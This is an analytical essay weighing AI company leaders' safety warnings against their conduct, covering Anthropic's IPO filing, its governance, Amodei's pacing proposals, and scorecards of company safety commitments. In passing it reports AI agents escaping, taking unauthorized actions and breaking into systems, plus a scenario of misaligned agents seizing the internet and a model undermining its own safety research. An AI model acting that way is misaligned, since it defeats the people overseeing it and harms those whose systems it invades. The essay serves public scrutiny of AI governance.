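Anthropic was more willing to make claims of its own about lesser dangers. It wrote that "there is a risk" of AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The difference in tone is reasonable because Anthropic has test results on weapons and has had several break-ins, but it cannot have data on extinction. A lawyer would also want the company to attribute its most frightening claim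 to someone else.

It is unclear when Anthropic added the words "within our organization" to its prospectus. Reuters had seen a version by 28 September, almost three weeks after Hubinger's post. By then, an S-1 that attributed the fear only to outsiders would have been misleading. Companies that submit confidential drafts have to make them public before they start marketing the shares, so anyone can compare the June draft with the October filing. If the June draft already mentioned concern inside Anthropic, the company disclosed it voluntarily; if not, Hubinger's post probably forced the company to disclose it.

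Mills, who calls the S-1 "an unusually candid warning", and Mowshowitz seem to disagree because they are comparing it with different things. It is startlingly frank next to other companies' filings but tame next to Amodei's essays. Lovely's theory that the concern is sincere but bent by commercial pressure would predict the tamer tone. This could happen without anyone lying, if each lawyer, banker and executive who edited the draft made it sound slightly more ordinary.

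One of Anthropic's warnings bears on Zuckerberg's argument that legal liability will keep AI companies careful. Anthropic said an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could pay for. If the insurers together couldn't pay, Anthropic presumably couldn't either, and damages beyond what a company owns can't deter it.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and the length of the warning

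Several reporters measured Anthropic's frankness by counting pages. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page document, or about 28%. The document from SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most 15%.

Musk has warned about AI for longer than Amodei has, but the length of their companies' risk disclosures is a poor measure of how concerned either man is. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's S-1, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 in the S-1 of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to discuss human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, failing to secure enough computing power, or local opposition to data centres. Anthropic also depends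 on a few big customers, including SpaceX, for much of its revenue.

SpaceX also has rocket and satellite risks to disclose to investors, so AI would make up a smaller share of its warnings even if Musk greatly feared it. A fairer comparison would cover only the passages on advanced AI in each filing, including whether SpaceX mentions loss of control and whether it presents that risk as its own view or someone else's. Reuters found that few if any public companies had ever said their own technology might cause extinction, which implies that SpaceX's wording was milder.

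OpenAI would make the best comparison, but it has not yet published an S-1. It filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June, shortly after Anthropic, and Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. When OpenAI does publish an S-1, its lawyers will have been able to consult Anthropic's, and they will find it hard to leave out the risk of extinction because Altman signed the 2023 statement about it. Mentioning that risk will therefore be even weaker evidence of belief than it was in Anthropic's case.

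### What the public heard and what investors heard

Anthropic needed investors to see it as a growing business and everyone else to see it as a responsible one. Some of its statements to the two audiences are hard to reconcile.

| Subject | To the public | To investors, in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Amodei's September essay: building AI "too fast is reckless" | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |
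| Safety | "An obsession with safety" has been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start" | Safety work is "resource-intensive" and the returns are unclear, but "the market will reward it" |
| Self-improving AI | It is "not inevitable" and might make it easier for humans to lose control | Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, in Mowshowitz's summary |

The statements about speed don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down and Anthropic intends to keep releasing models until it does. Ten days after his essay, Anthropic released a new version of Opus, as Reuters noted in a report carried by The Straits Times (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Mowshowitz likewise read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of what Amodei had proposed only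 if its competitors did too.

Anthropic has put itself in an awkward position on safety. If the market really does reward safety, then spending on it is an investment like any other, and is little evidence of whether Anthropic would protect the public at a loss. Investors would like to hear that safety is a good investment, but Anthropic also told them that it couldn't say what the returns were, and it didn't disclose how much it spends. The best available figure comes from a separate statement in September, when Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That is not obviously the budget of a company obsessed with safety, though some safety work needs people more than chips, and one week is a tiny sample.

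Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, Anthropic was understating to shareholders how committed it is to safety, whereas the companies in earlier sections overstated their commitment to other audiences. That would be mildly reassuring about Anthropic's motives, but it would also mean that its new shareholders may be surprised and angry the next time it holds a model back.

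### Self-improvement as a business plan

The gap between the two audiences is widest on recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay for general readers from earlier in 2026, Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The essay's timeline ends with "Closing the loop", the point at which Claude could continuously improve Claude, dated "20XX?". Anthropic said this could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

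According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's S-1 is to close the loop by having AI improve itself. Anthropic had good reason to tell investors this, since they are paying for the chips. But a company that believes self-improvement might cause humans to lose control of AI, and also believes it must achieve self-improvement to survive, has described the trap that people worry about. In explaining how humans might lose control, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that because its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

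So the same fact appears in the S-1 as both a danger and a reason to buy the shares. This is a good place to check whether Anthropic exaggerates, because fear and greed both give it a reason to make the technology sound more advanced. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) writes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a company about to list has an interest in projecting an acceleration. The post reproduces charts from Anthropic's roadshow, its presentations to prospective investors.

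Outsiders have one partial check on Anthropic's claims, an assessment that the company commissioned from METR and that was published on 5 November, between the filing and the sale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in a year about as much as they would previously have improved in two, and that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors. But companies normally protect trade secrets, METR had access that Salvaggio and other critics lack, and a false picture would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits after the sale two weeks later. The acceleration is probably real, though how much of it comes from the models is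 much less certain.

### Who controls the company

Hassabis could say that Google makes the decisions, and the listing might have given Amodei a similar excuse. Anthropic's founders made sure that it didn't. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public could buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

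- **Class A** is what investors bought in November. Each share has one vote.
- **Class F** is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven founders. It has no claim on profits, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. It lets them choose and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors.
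- **Class E** gives employees a vote on a few matters.
- **Class N** has no votes and belongs mostly to business partners.

Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose the board. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might also lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

The Class F share is ambiguous evidence of motive, because founders would create it whether they wanted to protect a mission or simply liked being in charge. Zuckerberg has had similar control of Meta for years and uses it to oppose slowing AI development. The Trust is more informative, because people who want power don't usually give control of most board seats to outsiders they can't influence with stock.

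But the founders can take the board back by dissolving the Trust, which according to NPR requires all seven to agree and a majority of voting shareholders to approve. Roberto Tallarita, one of the Harvard researchers who checked what companies did after signing the Business Roundtable's promise, said that if the trustees wanted to hold a powerful model back for a few months, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against them. Each founder now has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and most employees would lose money if the share price fell. Because all seven founders must agree, one worried founder could block the change. That protection is weaker if they are all rich, old friends, and convinced that Anthropic has to win.

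Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees may be very good at spotting conflicts of interest but poorly equipped to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

Shareholders can also put pressure on Anthropic without voting, by selling their shares. A falling share price makes it harder to recruit people with stock and to raise more money. Anthropic has also made a long delay harder to afford by signing roughly $800 billion of computing contracts, some of which require minimum payments whatever the demand. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could afford a short one now, but perhaps not one lasting years. Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion on hand even before the sale, and its operations were bringing in cash.

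The founders don't seem to have listed the company to cash out quickly. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares, about 2.4%, and Anthropic received the money from the rest. This fits equally well with ordinary ambition and with the argument that a careful company needs a great deal of capital to stay at the frontier.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price for the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause.

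The date was obviously chosen to embarrass the company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, has advised its competitor xAI. Signing also required as little of signatories as the Center's 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. But these points don't answer the accusation about self-improvement, which the S-1 largely supports. Anthropic can hardly deny that it is racing, so its defence would have to be that racing is the safer choice.

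Amodei gave something like an answer the next morning, before he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. NPR's report doesn't mention any condition about competitors.

Taken literally, this is a stronger promise than the one Anthropic had deleted nine months earlier, and stronger than anything Mowshowitz found in the S-1. It is also much vaguer, because the old policy specified which test results would make the company stop, whereas Amodei decides what counts as "confidence". Courts usually treat such language as optimism that no sensible investor relies on, so shareholders would struggle to sue over it. Anthropic's strongest promise therefore exposed it to the least legal risk. Amodei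 may well have meant it, and because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, he would have trouble blaming shareholders if he broke it.

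## The calls to slow the frontier

Amodei promised at the Nasdaq to take as long as safety required, but he didn't publish any numbers until eleven days later. By then he had been calling for the whole industry to slow down since September, and employees at four companies had been asking for something similar since July.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to an excerpt in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

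The letter had management's support. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei signed it, along with two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed it within hours. Endorsing it was easy because it didn't commit anyone to slowing down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means", and that defending any particular way of pacing AI is much harder than saying you are in favour of pacing.

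Some people in the industry thought the letter caused the training pauses that followed, according to Fortune. But OpenAI also had a break-in to deal with, which is enough to explain its pause. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after its own incidents, to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Anthropic had apparently slowed down a little without publicising it. A company that paused only for show would have announced the pause, although doing so would also have meant admitting that the guardrails needed work.

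### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei (2026) began *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, with his reasons for building AI at all. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If he believes that, he must think every month of delay leaves some patients without a cure, which makes his call to slow down a little more credible than the same call from someone who expects nothing good from AI. But wanting to cure diseases is also a comfortable reason to continue work that has made him a billionaire, and a person can talk himself into continuing for that reason without being greedy.

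He says two things changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next models. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought every AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

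Anthropic was already calling in June for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, so the break-in can't be the whole explanation. It probably strengthened a view that Amodei was already forming.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess models that were still in training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
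2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This depends on Anthropic's rivals and also on governments, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify that they were complying.

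The step Anthropic took alone isn't enough to slow AI development, because an evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast but can't make it stop. The other two steps would slow development, but both require others to act first. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account Anthropic would lose little if everyone agreed. The September plan is good evidence that Amodei was willing to let outsiders watch his company, but much weaker evidence that he was willing to fall behind competitors.

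### How Altman, Musk and Trump replied

Altman agreed within hours, calling embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promising, "we will do the same." Musk replied, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes both replies. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

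Grech accuses Altman and Musk of cowardice because neither defended the proposal after Trump attacked it. But Grech wrote this only three days after the attack, and Altman returned to the subject in November. Of the three men's replies, Musk's is the least informative, because he promised nothing and a general slowdown would have helped xAI catch up.

Grech contrasts them with Amodei, who he says has suffered for his position through the Pentagon's blacklisting and the export order on Anthropic's models. Both came months before the essay and concerned other disputes. But Amodei knew from them how this administration could treat a company that annoyed it, so he took a real risk by publishing the essay with a stock market listing weeks away.

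Trump soon softened his position. On 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In his November essay, Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Depending on their contracts, these auditors may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

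### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
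- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing.** The law would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

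Amodei's proposal was tougher than the leaked draft bill that Anthropic's staff had been showing to Congress. He now wanted testers to be licensed, the government to be able to block models through an administrative process instead of a court, and federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

He may have been correcting a text he hadn't read, as he later said, or responding to its critics. The politics had also changed. After November's elections, Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that power in Washington would soon shift and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects stricter laws anyway can win goodwill by proposing some. But Amodei also wrote that complying with the new law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued, and a company mainly trying to protect itself probably wouldn't have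 volunteered that.

He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic wouldn't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it could use it for safety and security work. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was moving staff to safety work, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

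### How much the waits slow Anthropic down

Anthropic's wait of fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive pressure and investors, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The gap is useful evidence because it shows how long Amodei is willing to wait, which is two weeks if Anthropic waits alone and two or three months if its rivals have to wait too.

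Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 by 1 September, 84 days later. A 14-day wait would take up a sixth of that interval, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it. Release dates are only a rough guide, since the wait starts when training ends.

The wait also delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes 2 times as fast with the old model as it would unaided, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. During the 14-day wait, researchers do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 35. With the new model, they can make up the missing 7 days' worth in 2.8 days, which is how far the wait sets them back. The delay carries over to the next model, though, and grows as more models go through the same wait.

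Two groups estimated the total effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One estimate comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the other from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
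|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, with a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range, and the two estimates are based on the same model, so they don't confirm each other. But even the largest delay in the table is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

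The pretraining delay looks smaller still. Lifland's modelling suggests that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because Amodei is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. A large sacrifice by a company would be evidence of its motives even if it did the public very little good.

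Nobody has published the delay's financial cost. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale, so Anthropic loses only what the new model would have added. If that were, say, $20 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion. Anthropic can use the chips for something else while it waits. The greater danger is that customers switch to OpenAI and don't come back. The pause on releases may cost more than the pretraining delay because it can keep a finished product off the market, but outsiders don't know which models it affects or how long it will last.

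### Other reasons for the pretraining delay

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. If so, the company was presenting a routine gap in its schedule as a pause.

Another reader replied that somebody at Anthropic would expose a trick like that. This is a fair point, since the company's researchers have publicly contradicted it. Many employees must also know when the next pretraining run was supposed to start, and Amodei gave specific months. A completely fake delay therefore seems unlikely, though it is easier to believe that the delay was partly convenient. The training schedule from October would show how convenient it was.

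Anthropic also had a business reason to secure its model weights better, because a thief who copied them could compete with Anthropic without paying for the training. That reason may have become more urgent in November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, though some experts thought the rumours overblown. By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography on 5 December, they had told the US government about weaknesses they had found and restricted access to the findings.

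Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. A discovery isn't an incident, so his denial doesn't rule out this explanation. It would still be a safety reason, but a more specific and urgent one than the "higher standard of safety" he gave.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, far more than six weeks without a new model could plausibly cost. The rise doesn't by itself show that investors rewarded the delay, or that the delay was no sacrifice.

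But the shares had swung widely since the listing, and this was only their seventh day of trading. On the second day they hovered around $86, about 11% below the first day's close, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. On the Friday before the essay they rose 10.98% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). To isolate the effect of an announcement, economists usually subtract the market's movement and compare the remainder with the stock's normal swings. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), which leaves a gain of more than 14 percentage points. Six earlier days of trading, with moves of about 11% in both directions, are too few to show how unusual that gain was.

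In *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界 linked the early rise to other news, rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and didn't mention the delay.

Even if the essay did cause the rise, we couldn't tell why from the price. Investors may have expected fewer accidents or gentler laws, or guessed that a model needing so much security must be very powerful. To judge Amodei's motives, we also need to know what he expected when he decided on the delay. The week before the essay, the shares had fallen below the $83 that investors paid in the listing. Most chief executives would have thought it risky to announce a delay to the next product then.

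### Whether a long slowdown needs China

Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control. If all progress stopped during each wait, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows for research continuing with the older model, is less than half that.

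Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. His principle is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster. Amodei defends continuing on the grounds that stopping might not delay it, because less careful companies would carry on.

Lifland is more favourable to the essay. He supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and thinks waiting periods are promising, though he would make them longer. He disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so it would need an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development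 as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei's own figures give some support to Lifland's argument. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. Amodei is relying heavily on export controls and supports three bills in Congress to tighten them. He also proposed coordination with China in September and has welcomed a small first step, a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

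### Whether racing to lead undercuts the aim

Amodei's essay contains his fullest explanation of the race to the top. As he describes it, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says the race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

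Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which could mislead rivals about what recruits care about. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes everyone else race faster. If he is right that even the best company's safety practices are far from good enough, spreading them is not worth speeding up the whole industry.

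Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the others upward "with more force", though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

The events of 2026 suggest that the leader doesn't always set the example. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to copy embedded evaluators, which is the sort of imitation Amodei describes. But in August OpenAI was the company in trouble, and it announced a training pause before Anthropic disclosed any of its own. Fortune wrote soon afterwards that the two seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety, without slowing so much that customers left. Competition can evidently spread safety measures that place little burden on either company, but it hasn't yet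 led either of them to accept a long delay.

### Which commitments the companies have carried out

Anthropic has started to keep its promise about evaluators. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with them, and METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for their November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The METR review suggests the researchers had substantial access, but a single review at the company's invitation is narrower than the ongoing access Amodei promised.

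Altman promised to do the same, but it is less clear that he has kept his word. METR had investigated OpenAI's break-in before he made that promise, and OpenAI later dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact. He would clearly have kept it if OpenAI gave a named team permanent access and the freedom to report what it found.

OpenAI has stopped training twice, both times after its agents had escaped. Its newer proposals depend on other companies. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become. Pachocki had suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training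 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so appear weaker than it was.

Of Anthropic's own measures, moving staff is the most credible so far. The company had transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves would be hard to fake because the employees involved would know, and they reduce the company's capacity to build models. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is evidence of effort but also raises doubts about how secure those systems were before.

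The pretraining delay runs until January at the earliest, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. The 14-day wait will be harder to check, because it concerns how Anthropic's researchers use a model the public may not know exists. An embedded evaluator with access to the usage logs could tell whether they had waited.

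## Promises checked against conduct across companies

Calvin and Amodei each chose which of Anthropic's decisions to list. Several research groups have avoided this selection problem by scoring many companies on the same questions.

### Which promises companies keep

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises about safety to the White House. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI did not. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories.

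The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, such as whether a company offered rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

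The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average score of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. They did next worst on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight zeros. The second result is better evidence of broken promises, because a company might have excellent security and say little about it to avoid helping thieves, but a reward for finding flaws is useless if nobody knows about it.

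The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models of that kind and got full marks automatically, and the other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they would want customers to know anyway. Only Google and Inflection AI showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and OpenAI, the top scorer, did not.

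The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, signing early was a sign of how these companies already operated and may not have changed them. But the original signers of the Business Roundtable's statement had worse legal records than their peers, so early signing doesn't reliably indicate good conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises in future report what they did to keep them, partly to show whether the promises changed anything.

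### How firmly companies bind themselves

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. When SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, evaluated the frameworks, twelve companies had published one and six others that had made the promise had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave higher scores for wording like "we will" than for "we may consider".

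Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because SaferAI set a high standard, based on industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without devising new measures.

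Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders have little way to tell when a company has accepted too much. Most also qualified their commitments to pause with phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave the decision to their executives.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, and the revised one replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The revision also allowed the company to compare risks with those of competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

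xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its public wording while keeping or even improving its internal practice. Still, outsiders can hold it only to the wording.

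### Whether the loudest warnings go with the best scores

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. On a scale from F to A+, no company scored above a C+. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which includes their plans for controlling future systems, and the best grade there was a D+.

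The Institute organised the 2023 call for a pause, and some of its experts have ties to the companies' opponents. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, and OpenAI had subpoenaed Nathan Calvin over his work there. Musk's lawyers had put forward Stuart Russell as a witness in their case against OpenAI. But OpenAI ranked second and Musk's company failed the assessment, so these ties don't seem to have decided the ranking.

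The table sets the scores of the main American companies beside what their leaders had said by mid-2026.

| Company | Leader's warnings | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 | White House promises | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: frequent and specific, with roughly a 25% chance of catastrophe | 2.66 | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Altman: stark in 2015 and early 2023, more optimistic by 2025 | 2.28 | 83% | 33% |
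| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: regular, though Google's own chief executive says much less | 2.01 | 77% (Google) | 20% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: called deception by AI a "longer-term theoretical" risk | 1.32 | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | Musk: frequent since 2014; told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all" | 0.65 | Did not sign | 16% |

If xAI is excluded, companies whose leaders warn more seem to score better on the Index. One reasonable ranking of the other four leaders by how much they warn is Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg, and their companies' scores fall in the same order. A random ranking of the four would match that order 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time.

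But the only reason to leave xAI out is that it doesn't fit the pattern. If we put Musk second, after Amodei, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.4. (This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) A random ranking of five companies would reach at least 0.4 about a quarter of the time. Moving one company can therefore make a strong correlation much weaker, and people could reasonably disagree about where to put Altman or Musk.

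The companies also differ in many other ways. xAI is the youngest of the five, and Google has far more lawyers and researchers than most of its competitors. With five companies and at least as many plausible explanations, even a perfect correlation would not show which explanation was correct.

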